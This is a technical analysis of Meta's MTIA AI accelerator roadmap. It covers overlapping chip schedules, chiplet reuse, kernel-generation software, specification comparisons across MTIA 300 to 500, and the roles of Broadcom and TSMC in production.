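| Chip | Work starts | Stage at month 24 | Mass deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Entering data centres | Month 24 |
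| B | Month 6 | Samples in testing | Month 30 |
| C | Month 12 | At the factory | Month 36 |
| D | Month 18 | In design | Month 42 |

When each chip takes two years to develop and work on a new one starts every six months, the first comes out after 24 months and another follows every six months. Because nothing comes out in those first 24 months, Meta must have been working on at least the first three of its chips well before it announced the schedule in March 2026.

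The real number of projects may not be exactly four. If Meta can develop some of the chips in 18 months, it needs only three at once. A second tape-out that adds six months would extend a project to 30 months, and if every chip took that long, Meta would need five.

There is some direct evidence that Meta's projects overlap. In September 2026, 杨 reported on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that engineers were testing the first samples of MTIA 450 while the design of MTIA 500 was about a month from completion (*Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*). *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, July 2026) also mentions an MTIA 600.

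That would make four projects in the summer of 2026, with MTIA 400 on its way into data centres and MTIA 600 presumably at an early stage. This number may match the calculation partly by luck, since nobody outside Meta knows when each project began.

Overlapping projects are expensive. If every chip takes the same amount of work, two chips a year need four times as many engineers as one chip every two years. They also require at least two tape-outs a year, at tens of millions of dollars each. Most designs need more than one tape-out, so four or more a year would not be surprising. A chip made of several new chiplets also needs a separate set of masks for each chiplet.

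Meta also has less time to recover the cost of each design. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip costs $300 million to develop and Meta installs 300,000 chips a year. Development adds $500 to the cost of each chip if Meta keeps installing the same design for two years, and $2,000 if it moves to a new one after six months. The schedule therefore makes sense only if Meta installs very many chips, or if each new design is much cheaper to develop than one started from scratch.

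If a chip slips by six months, it arrives at the same time as its successor, and Meta would have little reason to install it. But if Meta skips a chip, the next one is due only six months later. When Meta cancelled its first chip's rollout in 2022, it had no such replacement and bought GPUs.

Overlap also delays learning. In the example, engineers can first see how chip A behaves in a large fleet when it enters data centres in month 24. By then chip B is in testing and chip C is at the factory, so D is the first chip whose design can still change easily. The traffic deadlock in MTIA 200 appeared only under heavy load. On a six-month schedule, a similar flaw could be in two more chips before anyone noticed it.

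All of this needs a stable group of experienced engineers, and Ma and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, doubt that Meta has one. They report that some of its chip engineers left during 2026 for start-ups and for companies such as Arm and Nvidia. They also describe frequent changes of plan, unclear responsibilities and six-monthly performance reviews that encourage short-term projects. Their article is openly critical and relies partly on unnamed former employees, so it may overstate the disorder. But departures are a particular risk for this schedule, because an engineer who leaves may be needed on several chips at once.

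### Reusing chiplets and racks

Meta tries to limit the cost of overlap by changing only part of the system each time. It builds each accelerator from separate chiplets for computing, networking, and input and output. Meta says it can upgrade each chiplet independently and so make improvements "in months rather than years".

In principle this saves work and time. If a chip has three kinds of chiplet and only one changes, engineers have one die to design, verify and tape out instead of three. They can also keep the others on an older and cheaper process node. But the connections between the chiplets have to stay compatible, and engineers still have to test the finished package. New memory can also require changes to the die that controls it.

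Meta has not said which chiplets it carries over unchanged, so the actual saving is hard to judge. The general layout clearly persists, since MTIA 300 and MTIA 500 both have two network chiplets. But the computing part changes from one chiplet in MTIA 300 to two in MTIA 400 and four smaller ones in MTIA 500. MTIA 500 also adds a chiplet for connections to the host, so it must need at least two new dies. "Months rather than years" may be true of some upgrades, but probably not of MTIA 500 as a whole.

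The second kind of reuse is easier to verify. MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share the same chassis, rack and network, so Meta can put a new chip into a system it has already tested. MTIA 300 uses a different system. Its racks hold 16 chips, while MTIA 400 comes in a liquid-cooled system of 72 chips that takes up the space of several server racks. MTIA 400 is therefore the difficult step, because Meta has to introduce a new chip and a new system together. MTIA 450 and 500 should be quicker to install.

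Meta also designed the cooling to work in existing data centres. Liquid carries heat away from the chips, and equipment beside them passes that heat to the air, so a data centre doesn't need its own supply of cooling liquid to house the system.

A shared rack has to suit the most demanding chip that will go into it. Tom's Hardware lists a maximum design power of 1,200 watts for MTIA 400 and 1,700 watts for MTIA 500. For 72 chips, this comes to

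$$72 \times 1.2\ \text{kW} = 86.4\ \text{kW} \quad\text{and}\quad 72 \times 1.7\ \text{kW} = 122.4\ \text{kW}.$$

The later system needs 42 per cent more power for the chips alone, and a similar increase in cooling. Even if the chips fit the same space, some sites will need new equipment before they can take MTIA 500, unless Meta allowed for the increase from the start.

### Software for each new chip

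Software could delay the schedule even if every chip arrives on time. A model consists of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or sorting a list. For each operator, an accelerator needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on that hardware. PyTorch's full library has more than 540 operators, and a kernel that is fast on one chip may run slowly on the next or not at all.

Meta tries to limit this work by supporting tools its engineers already use. They write models in PyTorch, and Meta's compilers translate these for MTIA. They can write kernels in Triton, a language similar to Python that hides many details of the hardware. To serve language models, they use vLLM, an open-source program that manages users' requests. A plug-in replaces important operators in vLLM with MTIA versions. Meta says models need no rewriting for MTIA and that it can run the same production model on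 GPUs and its own chips.

*KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper by a team at Meta, explains that below that level, a single missing operator can stop a model from running on a new accelerator. Meta then has to delay the launch or run part of the model on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to requests that have to finish in under 100. The team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one platform. At that rate, 100 kernels would take one person 4 to 15 years. The team already considered this unsustainable with new hardware every 12 to 18 months, and a new MTIA chip every six months would make it worse.

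Meta's engineers have described three ways of reducing the work. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Triton for MTIA*, present a compiler that lets Triton kernels run on Meta's hardware. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, use language models to write large numbers of correct kernels with a system called TritorX. KernelEvolve also uses language models, but mainly to make kernels faster. The three groups tested their work on different chips:

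| Work | Date | MTIA hardware tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues (TritorX) | December 2025 | MTIA 200, and a simulation of an unnamed later chip |
| *KernelEvolve* | July 2026 | MTIA 200 and "MTIA v3", very probably MTIA 300 |
| Zhu and colleagues (Triton for MTIA) | August 2026 | MTIA 200 |

Hammond and colleagues don't name the generation of their physical chips, but the design they describe matches MTIA 200.

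Triton was made for GPUs, where many threads each work on their own piece of data. On MTIA 200, small processor cores send commands to fixed circuits that work on whole blocks of data, and the program has to manage the on-chip memory itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote a new compiler that assigns each operation to a circuit and schedules data movement. Meta had earlier created its own language for MTIA, KNYFE. It produced fast kernels, but only the most experienced engineers could use it comfortably, and Meta abandoned it in favour of Triton.

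On MTIA 200, the new compiler's kernels for matrix multiplication reached over 80 per cent of the hardware's theoretical limit, about the same as kernels experts had written in the lower-level language C++. By mid-2025 Meta was using Triton kernels in about 60 types of model, where they accounted for half of the layers and 47 per cent of the running time outside matrix multiplication. The number of model types had tripled in a quarter.

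Zhu and colleagues also moved 16 existing kernels from GPUs to MTIA 200. Eleven worked without being redesigned and were fast enough to use. Three needed small changes, and two needed substantial ones because the best way to organise the work differed between the chips. Some kernels had also produced wrong results because they relied on certain GPUs filling unused memory with zeros. Most of the code carries over, but somebody still has to check it, and the most complex kernels are the least likely to transfer. Moving from one MTIA chip to the next should be easier than moving from a GPU, but the paper doesn't test this.

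TritorX begins with the standard description of an operator and three example kernels. A language model writes a new kernel, and a checking program rejects it if it uses invalid code or calls an existing version of the operator. TritorX then compiles the kernel, runs it on an MTIA chip and compares the results with those from a CPU. If any step fails, the language model gets the error and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

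Hammond and colleagues tried this on 568 operators with more than 20,000 tests, and counted an operator only if it passed all of its tests. Over many runs, TritorX produced working kernels for 481 of them, or 84.7 per cent. The best standard single run covered 72 per cent. With 200 chips, 95 per cent of a run took two hours, and the hardest operators took another six to eight hours.

The result on the simulated chip matters most for Meta's schedule. In a single run, TritorX reached 73.1 per cent, about the same as on the physical chips. Engineers can therefore start on the kernels before the hardware exists. Hammond and colleagues also passed the failures they found to the compiler and chip teams. If this becomes routine, engineers can do much of the software work while a chip is still being designed or manufactured.

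Still, 85 per cent coverage is not enough if one missing operator can block a model. For four complete models, TritorX produced 80 to 87 per cent of the operators needed. People would have to write the rest, which are probably harder. TritorX also checks kernels only for correctness, so some that pass could be too slow to use.

KernelEvolve is designed for that second problem. It treats the task as a search through many versions of a kernel, and scores each version by

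$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the new kernel}}.$$

A kernel that fails or gives a wrong answer scores zero. A language model uses the scores, errors and timing measurements from earlier versions to write a new one. Public language models contain little information about MTIA, so the system also gives them Meta's internal documentation. The same method could work for later chips once their documentation is ready.

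*KernelEvolve* reports correct kernels for all 160 operators tested on MTIA v3, an Nvidia GPU and an AMD GPU. These were mostly simple operators, so the perfect score isn't directly comparable with TritorX's 84.7 per cent. On one kind of convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring items in a sequence, the new kernel was 6.5 times as fast as the PyTorch version on MTIA v3, but only 2.3 times as fast on Nvidia's H100. The larger gain on Meta's chip is due as much to the weaker starting point as to the new kernel, since Nvidia's existing software is more mature.

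Two operations that prepare data for recommendation models allow a rare comparison between MTIA generations. On MTIA 200, PyTorch lacked five operators that the first operation needed and two that the second needed. On MTIA v3, it still lacked three of those five and one of those two. KernelEvolve's kernels avoided the missing operators and were usually faster than the PyTorch versions, but on MTIA v3 the kernel for the first operation ran 20 per cent slower with the largest batch of data. Meta uses the PyTorch version in such cases.

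The team says that KernelEvolve can cut the time between installing new hardware and using it in production from months to hours. Its evidence supports this for individual kernels at most. A complete model also has to run reliably and cheaply under real traffic, and one of Meta's most important models took eight months to reach that point on MTIA 200. None of the three papers includes tests on a physical MTIA 400, 450 or 500, which will mostly run language models rather than recommendation models.

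Meta has cancelled Olympus, a chip planned for 2028 or 2029 that would have done both training and inference, using GPU-style technology from Rivos, a start-up Meta bought in 2025. Ma and colleagues attribute the cancellation to an overambitious design and software that was far from ready, while Song, as 杨 reports, emphasised cost and said that a chip about 30 per cent more expensive would be unacceptable at Meta's scale. Both explanations could be true. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta will now keep its existing architecture through MTIA 600, so its engineers can go on reusing the software they have.

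## What changes from MTIA 400 to 450 to 500

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 fit the same rack and will run mostly the same software, but some changes between them are much larger than others. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* reproduces the specifications Meta published in March 2026. The rows on chiplets come from Meta's technical post and, for MTIA 450, from heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027*. A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.

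| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main workload | Recommendation training | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| 16-bit compute (BF16), petaflops | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 8-bit compute (FP8/MX8), petaflops | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 4-bit compute (MX4), petaflops | – | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| HBM capacity, gigabytes | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
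| HBM bandwidth, terabytes a second | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Maximum design power, watts | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Compute chiplets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4, smaller |
| Other chiplets | 2 network | 2 network, 1 host connection | Probably as MTIA 400 | 2 network, 1 host connection |
| Scale-up domain | 16 chips | 72 chips | 72 chips | 72 chips |
| Bandwidth within the domain, each way, terabytes a second | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
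| Bandwidth beyond it, each way, gigabytes a second | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tom's Hardware and Wccftech publish the same performance figures, which match the percentages in Meta's own text. Other sources differ on a few points.

ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that MTIA 400 has a memory bandwidth of 9.4 terabytes a second. This is unlikely to be a typing error, because the talk also put the chip's memory bandwidth at 46 times that of MTIA 200, which is 204.8 gigabytes a second, and that works out to the same figure. Meta may have run the memory slightly faster by then. MTIA 400 has eight stacks of HBM3E with 1,024 data lines each, so raising the speed of each line from 9 to 9.2 gigabits a second would raise the total from 9.2 to 9.4 terabytes a second.

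heise online counts only four stacks on the chip. Each would then have to hold 72 gigabytes and deliver 2.3 terabytes a second, which is well beyond HBM3E, so eight is almost certainly right. For MTIA 500, SiliconANGLE gives a maximum of 516 gigabytes, probably a slip for 512.

*OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) gives MTIA 300's bandwidth within the rack as 6.4 terabits (800 gigabytes) a second, which matches the eight-adapter set-up that Bland and colleagues describe.

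### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt together, so the chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it on every token in the prompt. Arithmetic is usually the limit here. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a stage that engineers call decode. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip can't work on several at once for the same user. As on MTIA 200, it has to read the parameters again every time. If nothing else takes any time, then

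$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}.$$

Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 35 at 4 bits. The table gives the upper bound for one user running it on one chip.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read 70 GB | 11.5 ms | 7.6 ms | 3.8 ms | 2.5 ms |
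| Upper bound at 8 bits, tokens per second | 87 | 131 | 263 | 394 |
| Upper bound at 4 bits, tokens per second | – | 263 | 526 | 789 |

Real speeds would be lower because no chip uses its full memory bandwidth all the time and the model also has to read data besides its parameters.

Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which MTIA 400 could do in 23 microseconds at its peak 8-bit speed. Reading the parameters from memory would take 7.6 milliseconds, over 300 times as long.

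The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once and generates a token for each user. But each user also has a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, and the chip has to read every user's cache as well. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or about 1.64 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. With 100 such users, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes of parameters and 164 gigabytes of cache, or 234 gigabytes in total, to generate one token for each user.

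That takes MTIA 400 about 25 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 39 tokens a second. The maximum is 79 on MTIA 450 and 118 on MTIA 500. The arithmetic for all 100 users would take MTIA 400 less than 3 milliseconds, so memory is still the limit. Arithmetic would matter more with shorter conversations and more users.

Some companies avoid the problem by keeping parameters in memory on the processor itself, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less. According to 杨, Song told reporters in September that MTIA 450 and its relatives rely mainly on HBM and are meant for general rather than ultra-fast inference.

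### MTIA 400: denser computing and a larger domain

MTIA 400 has twice as many compute chiplets as MTIA 300, but five times its 8-bit throughput. ServeTheHome's report explains most of the difference. Each compute chiplet has a grid of 8 by 6 processing elements, plus a spare row, which gives the chip 96 working elements. MTIA 300 has 72, so the number rose by only a third. The remaining factor is

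$$\frac{5}{96/72} = 3.75,$$

which has to come from more work per element or a faster clock. Meta said at Hot Chips that it had packed the multiplying circuits more densely, and this is probably the larger part.

The chip also has circuits for MX4. In the standard version of this format, 32 numbers share one scaling factor, and each is stored as one of a few 4-bit values, such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Suppose three of the numbers are 0.011, 0.019 and 0.048, and the shared factor is 1/128. Dividing by the factor gives about 1.4, 2.4 and 6.1, which the chip rounds to 1.5, 2 and 6. Multiplying these by the factor gives about 0.012, 0.016 and 0.047, so the middle number is off by 18 per cent. Language models can often tolerate errors like this, but engineers have to check each model.

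MTIA 400 can still run recommendation models. It can fetch 64 scattered values from memory in a single clock cycle, which presumably helps with embedding tables. It also has two new kinds of cache for embeddings, one of which keeps the most frequently used parts of the tables close to the chip. Meta's label for MTIA 400, "general", seems more accurate than ServeTheHome's, "inference chip", because ServeTheHome also lists a variant of MX8 for training, in which each block of 16 by 16 values shares a scaling factor.

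A new chiplet connects the chip to its host computer over PCIe. According to heise online, it also contains the processor that controls the accelerator. The two network chiplets together have twelve connections of 800 gigabits a second, the same number as on MTIA 300, but Meta now uses all of them inside the scale-up domain, so bandwidth within the domain rose to 1.2 terabytes a second while bandwidth beyond it halved.

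The domain grew from 16 chips to 72, which sit on 18 trays of four. Sunkad and Baldonado previewed a rack of 72 accelerators, presumably this one, that uses switches with a capacity of 102.4 terabits a second. Each switch can serve 128 of the 800-gigabit connections. The 72 chips have 12 connections each, or 864 in total, so a rack needs at least seven switches.

A bigger domain has more memory, about 20.7 terabytes compared with 3.5 in a rack of MTIA 300s, so it can hold much larger models. It can also generate text faster, because each chip reads only its own share of the parameters. If Meta split Llama 3 70B across eight MTIA 400s, the time needed to read the parameters for each token would fall from 7.6 milliseconds to 0.95.

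The chips would also need time to combine their results. In the standard way of splitting a model, every layer needs two AllReduces, so Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, needs 160 for each token. At 6 microseconds each, roughly the best that Bland and colleagues measured on MTIA 300, these would take 0.96 milliseconds and lower the upper bound from 1,050 tokens a second to about 520. Meta may have made AllReduces faster on MTIA 400, and the software can overlap some of them with other work.

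On paper, MTIA 400 compares well with Blackwell, the GPU family Nvidia was selling when Meta announced its plan. According to XPU.pub, MTIA 400 has more memory bandwidth and higher peak compute than Blackwell, and as much memory as the later Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra has higher peak 4-bit compute, at about 15 petaflops. In practice, Nvidia's GPUs probably get closer to their peak specifications because Nvidia's software is more mature.

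### MTIA 450: twice the bandwidth

Compared with MTIA 300, MTIA 400 increased compute much more than memory bandwidth. It can do about 650 8-bit operations for every byte it reads from HBM, up from about 200. That suits training and prompt processing, but most of the extra compute would go unused during decode. MTIA 450 lowers the ratio to 380.

It does this mainly by doubling the memory bandwidth to 18.4 terabytes a second. heise online suggests that the chip uses HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, which would fit Meta's figures. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as HBM3E, so eight stacks with each line still at 9 gigabits a second would deliver the bandwidth in Meta's table. The capacity stays at 288 gigabytes.

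The other large increase is in 4-bit throughput, which rises by 75 per cent. Throughput at 8 and 16 bits rises by only 17 per cent, about as much as power. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's throughput, as it does on MTIA 400, but going from 8 to 4 bits on MTIA 450 triples it. A model that loses too much accuracy at 4 bits would therefore miss most of the gain in throughput, but would still benefit from the faster memory.

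Meta says the extra 4-bit arithmetic is for the feed-forward networks in mixture-of-experts models. A feed-forward network is the part of each layer that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has many of them in each layer and sends each token through only a few. MTIA 450 can also multiply numbers in different low-precision formats without software converting them first. Engineers could, for example, store a model's parameters at 4 bits and its intermediate results at 8. Meta has also added formats of its own, but its post doesn't describe them.

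The new hardware for attention deals with a different bottleneck. In attention, a model compares the current token with each earlier one and gives each pair a score. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token.

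The circuits that multiply matrices can't calculate these exponentials, so other parts of the chip have to do it. If Meta speeds up only the multiplication, softmax takes a growing share of the time. FlashAttention, a widely used method of calculating attention, works through the scores in small blocks so that the full set never has to go to HBM. This saves bandwidth, but the chip still has to calculate the exponentials and rescale its running totals as it goes. Meta says MTIA 450 relieves bottlenecks in softmax and FlashAttention, but doesn't say how the circuits work or how much time they save.

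In March, Meta described MTIA 450's bandwidth as "much higher than that of existing leading commercial products". Tom's Hardware takes these products to be Nvidia's H100 and H200, but the claim also held against Blackwell, which has about 8 terabytes a second. It may not hold when the chip arrives in 2027. According to ServeTheHome's report on AMD's talk at the same Hot Chips conference, AMD's new MI455X GPU has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and about 2.9 times the bandwidth of its predecessor. The predecessor has 8 terabytes a second, so the MI455X should have about 23. MTIA 450 would have roughly 20 per cent less bandwidth and a third less memory. It could still be the cheaper way to serve Meta's models, which is the comparison that matters most to Meta.

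### MTIA 500: four smaller compute chiplets

MTIA 500 has 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than MTIA 450 and 43 per cent more arithmetic throughput in every format, so the balance between the two hardly changes. It replaces MTIA 450's two compute chiplets with four smaller ones arranged in a square. Each can do 7.5 petaflops at 4 bits, compared with 10.5 for each chiplet in MTIA 450.

Meta says only that this "pushes the modular philosophy further". A well-known advantage of smaller dies is that a manufacturing defect ruins less silicon. If defects were scattered at random, with an average of 0.1 per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of 8-square-centimetre dies would have none, compared with 67 per cent of dies half that size. These figures are illustrative, and the real difference would be smaller because Meta's spare processing elements can stand in for faulty ones. The disadvantage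 is that more data has to cross between chiplets, which takes time and power.

Memory capacity is the only MTIA 500 specification that Meta gives as a range, 384 to 512 gigabytes. Eight 48-gigabyte stacks would provide the lower figure and eight 64-gigabyte stacks the higher, so Meta may not have decided which stacks to buy. If there are eight, each has to deliver 3.45 terabytes a second, 50% more than in MTIA 450. This would probably require a newer version of HBM4.

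The extra capacity lets Meta serve more users at once. After loading Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, MTIA 450 has room for about 130 of the 10,000-token conversations in the earlier example. MTIA 500 has room for about 190 with the smaller memory and 270 with the larger.

Memory bandwidth triples from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500, but bandwidth between chips within the scale-up domain stays at 1.2 terabytes a second for all three chips. The network is therefore more likely to limit MTIA 500's performance when a model is split across many chips. ServeTheHome reports that MTIA 500 will focus more on scaling, in line with an industry move towards domains of more than 72 chips, but Meta's March table gives it a domain of 72. Meta may have changed the plan, or ServeTheHome's remark may describe the industry more than the chip.

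### The 25-fold and 4.5-fold gains

Meta says that compute increases 25 times from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. It gets this number by comparing MTIA 300 at 8 bits with MTIA 500 at 4 bits:

$$\frac{30}{1.2} = 25.$$

With both chips at 8 bits, the gain is 8.3 times (10 ÷ 1.2), and it is the same at 16 bits. The remaining factor of three comes from changing the number format. Meta states the basis of the comparison in its post, but The Decoder and Tom's Hardware repeat the figure without explaining that basis.

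Meta's comparison of MTIA 300 at 8 bits with MTIA 500 at 4 bits is fair only for models that work equally well at 4 bits. MTIA 300 has no 4-bit circuits, so 8 bits is its fastest format, and users of such models don't care which format the chip uses. The comparison is also a poor guide to how fast the chip will generate text, because arithmetic is rarely the limit there. In the single-user example, the upper bound rises from 87 tokens a second on MTIA 300 at 8 bits to 789 on MTIA 500 at 4 bits, a factor of nine even with the same change of format.

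The bandwidth figure is more straightforward because it doesn't depend on the number format. Bandwidth rises from 6.1 to 27.6 terabytes a second, which is a factor of 4.5, as Meta says. Whether MTIA 400 has 9.2 or 9.4 terabytes a second doesn't affect this, since the comparison is between two other chips.

Both figures are for one chip, and MTIA 500 uses 2.1 times as much power as MTIA 300. Per watt, 8-bit arithmetic improves 3.9 times and bandwidth 2.1 times. The per-watt figures are probably more useful to a company whose data centres have a limited supply of electricity.

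### New designs and revisions

Most of the 8.3-fold gain at 8 bits over the three steps comes from MTIA 400, which had already finished lab testing when Meta announced the plan.

| | 300 to 400 | 400 to 450 | 450 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit compute | × 5 | × 1.17 | × 1.43 |
| 4-bit compute | New | × 1.75 | × 1.43 |
| HBM bandwidth | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| HBM capacity | × 1.33 | No change | × 1.33 to 1.78 |
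| Power | × 1.5 | × 1.17 | × 1.21 |
| Layout of chiplets | New | Probably no change | New |

MTIA 400 is a new design, although it keeps the basic structure of MTIA 300's processing elements and message engines. MTIA 450 is a revision of MTIA 400, building on it "with several updates", according to XPU.pub, which describes Meta's plan as a series of smaller, more frequent changes.

MTIA 450 is a larger revision than Nvidia's H200. heise online reports that MTIA 450 has revised compute chiplets, and that these chiplets contain the memory controllers on MTIA 400. A move to HBM4 would require new controllers, and the additional 4-bit and attention circuits also need space. Meta therefore needs new masks and a new tape-out for MTIA 450, with the usual risk of mistakes.

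MTIA 500 is harder to classify, but it is probably best described as a new package built from revised parts. Its compute chiplets are new dies in a new arrangement, which takes a lot of physical design work. The gains are moderate, though, and the processing elements inside may be close to those of MTIA 450.

Sources number the generations differently. Bland and colleagues count from MTIA 100 and call MTIA 300 the third generation. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) calls MTIA 450, code-named Arke, the third. 杨 does too, and calls MTIA 500, code-named Astrid, the fourth. Both presumably count from MTIA 300, the first of the four chips in the March announcement.

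If only MTIA 400 and 500 count as new designs, a six-month release interval means a new design about once a year, with MTIA 450 as a revision in between. Nvidia and AMD also aim for a new accelerator every year, so Meta's pace is less unusual than it appears. Meta's engineers still have to tape out and test a chip every six months, because the revision also needs new silicon.

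## Broadcom's and TSMC's parts in the schedule

Meta needs both Broadcom and TSMC to produce a new MTIA chip every six months. Broadcom helps turn Meta's designs into chips that a factory can make, and TSMC makes them. Both companies also work for Meta's competitors, so the schedule depends partly on how much engineering time and factory capacity Meta can get from them.

### The agreement of April 2026

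On 14 April 2026, about a month after publishing its schedule, Meta (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Broadcom to jointly develop several generations of MTIA. Meta committed to deploying chips that will draw more than 1 gigawatt of power in a first phase, and it expects the deployment to reach several gigawatts. Broadcom's announcement also gives a term running through 2029 and a 2-nanometre manufacturing process, neither of which appears in Meta's.

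Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, left Meta's board after two years and became an adviser on Meta's plans for its own chips. Meta gave the scale of its partnership with Broadcom as the reason. A director who runs a major supplier has a conflict of interest. Leaving the board removes the formal part of it, but Tan now advises on the plans that determine how much Meta buys from Broadcom.

Tan told investors on 3 June that Broadcom had received the order for the first gigawatt, which includes networking as well as accelerators, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Delivery would start in the second half of 2027. He expected Meta to deploy 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so about a third of that total was on order in June and the rest was a forecast.

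Broadcom's latest statements about Meta come from its next call, on 2 September. Tan said that the partnership "remains on track" and that Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript in English and Chinese. These are presumably MTIA 400, 450 and 500. He again gave a total of 3 gigawatts through 2028, this time for those three generations. He also expected production shipments of an MTIA chip during Broadcom's fourth quarter, which ran from early August to the beginning of November 2026.

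Those shipments come well before delivery of the 1-gigawatt order begins, so they must belong to a different order. Tan's timetable also allows longer gaps between chips than Meta's. If the first of the three chips shipped in early August 2026 and the third ships in late December 2027, they would be almost 17 months apart, an average interval of about eight and a half months. A chip that Broadcom delivers in December 2027 is also unlikely to be running in data centres in large numbers before 2028.

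Neither company has published a price. On the September call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated Broadcom's revenue at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, averaged over all its customers for custom accelerators. At that rate, Meta's 3 gigawatts would be worth $33 billion to $36 billion. Meta may pay more or less than the average, since the amount of memory in the chips and the amount of networking in the orders vary by customer.

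### Who does what

| Work | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, compilers and communication software | Meta | Papers and posts by Meta's engineers |
| Help with chip design, packaging and networking | Broadcom | Meta's announcement of April 2026 |
| Buying wafers, substrates and HBM | Probably Broadcom | Inference from Broadcom's results calls |
| Making the dies | TSMC | Meta's ISCA paper for MTIA 100 and 200, press reports for later chips |
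| Assembling servers and racks | Meta and other suppliers | Broadcom's statement that it sells only chips |

Meta's part of the work is the best documented, because its engineers have described the processing elements, message engines and software in detail. StorageReview reports that MTIA is based on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Meta can therefore design its own processor cores without licensing an instruction set from another company.

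Broadcom's share of the work is harder to determine because "chip design" can mean almost any stage from the first architecture to the final layout. Meta says it is building on Broadcom's platform for custom AI accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs.

Tan gave some idea of what the platform contains when he described Broadcom's work on Google's TPUs. He listed SerDes (circuits that send data off a chip at high speed), links between chiplets, HBM integration, and advanced packaging. MTIA 300 needs all of these. Bland and colleagues call it Meta's first chip with this kind of networking on board, and say that making it work efficiently took additional effort. Broadcom is a leading maker of networking chips, so its experience would be particularly useful there, but Meta has not said which blocks came from Broadcom.

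Tan also said in September that Meta had been on its "journey" with custom accelerators for three years, or since about 2023. That fits the estimate that work on MTIA 300 started around the end of that year or earlier.

Broadcom sells Meta finished chips, and Tan told investors that his forecasts are based on the wafers, substrates and HBM that Broadcom has secured. Broadcom is therefore probably TSMC's direct customer for MTIA. If so, Meta's access to TSMC's capacity depends on how much Broadcom has reserved and how it divides that capacity among its customers.

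### Which chip uses 2 nanometres

Neither company has publicly tied the 2-nanometre process to a particular MTIA generation. Meta has given full process details only for its first three chips, so the table marks the rest as inferences.

| | Compute dies | Other dies | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | 7 nm | None | Single die, no HBM |
| MTIA 200 | 5 nm | None | Single die, no HBM |
| MTIA 300 | 3 nm | Two network dies, 5 nm | CoWoS |
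| MTIA 400 | Probably 3 nm | Two network dies and one for the host connection, nodes unknown | Probably CoWoS |
| MTIA 450 | Probably 3 nm | Probably as MTIA 400 | Probably CoWoS |
| MTIA 500 | Probably 2 nm | Two network dies and one for the host connection, nodes unknown | Probably CoWoS |

According to ServeTheHome, Meta said at the Hot Chips conference that MTIA 300's "I/O die" is made on a 5-nanometre process. The term must refer to the network chiplets, which contain the connections to other accelerators.

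MTIA 400 is very unlikely to be the 2-nanometre chip. It had finished lab testing by March 2026, so Meta must have sent the design to the factory in 2025, and TSMC only began volume production at 2 nanometres in the last quarter of that year. Sending the design before volume production started would have been risky for a chip that also needed a new rack, though some companies do this.

The process used for MTIA 450 is less certain. Its samples came back in September 2026, late enough for a 2-nanometre design. But TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses a different kind of transistor from its 3-nanometre process, so engineers would have to redo the physical design and test it again rather than shrink an existing layout. That would defeat much of the purpose of a quick revision.

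The delivery dates suggest that the first gigawatt under the April agreement will use MTIA 500. Broadcom will start to deliver it in the second half of 2027, when MTIA 500 is due, while Meta plans to deploy MTIA 450 early that year. If the 2-nanometre claim refers to that first gigawatt, it very probably refers to MTIA 500.

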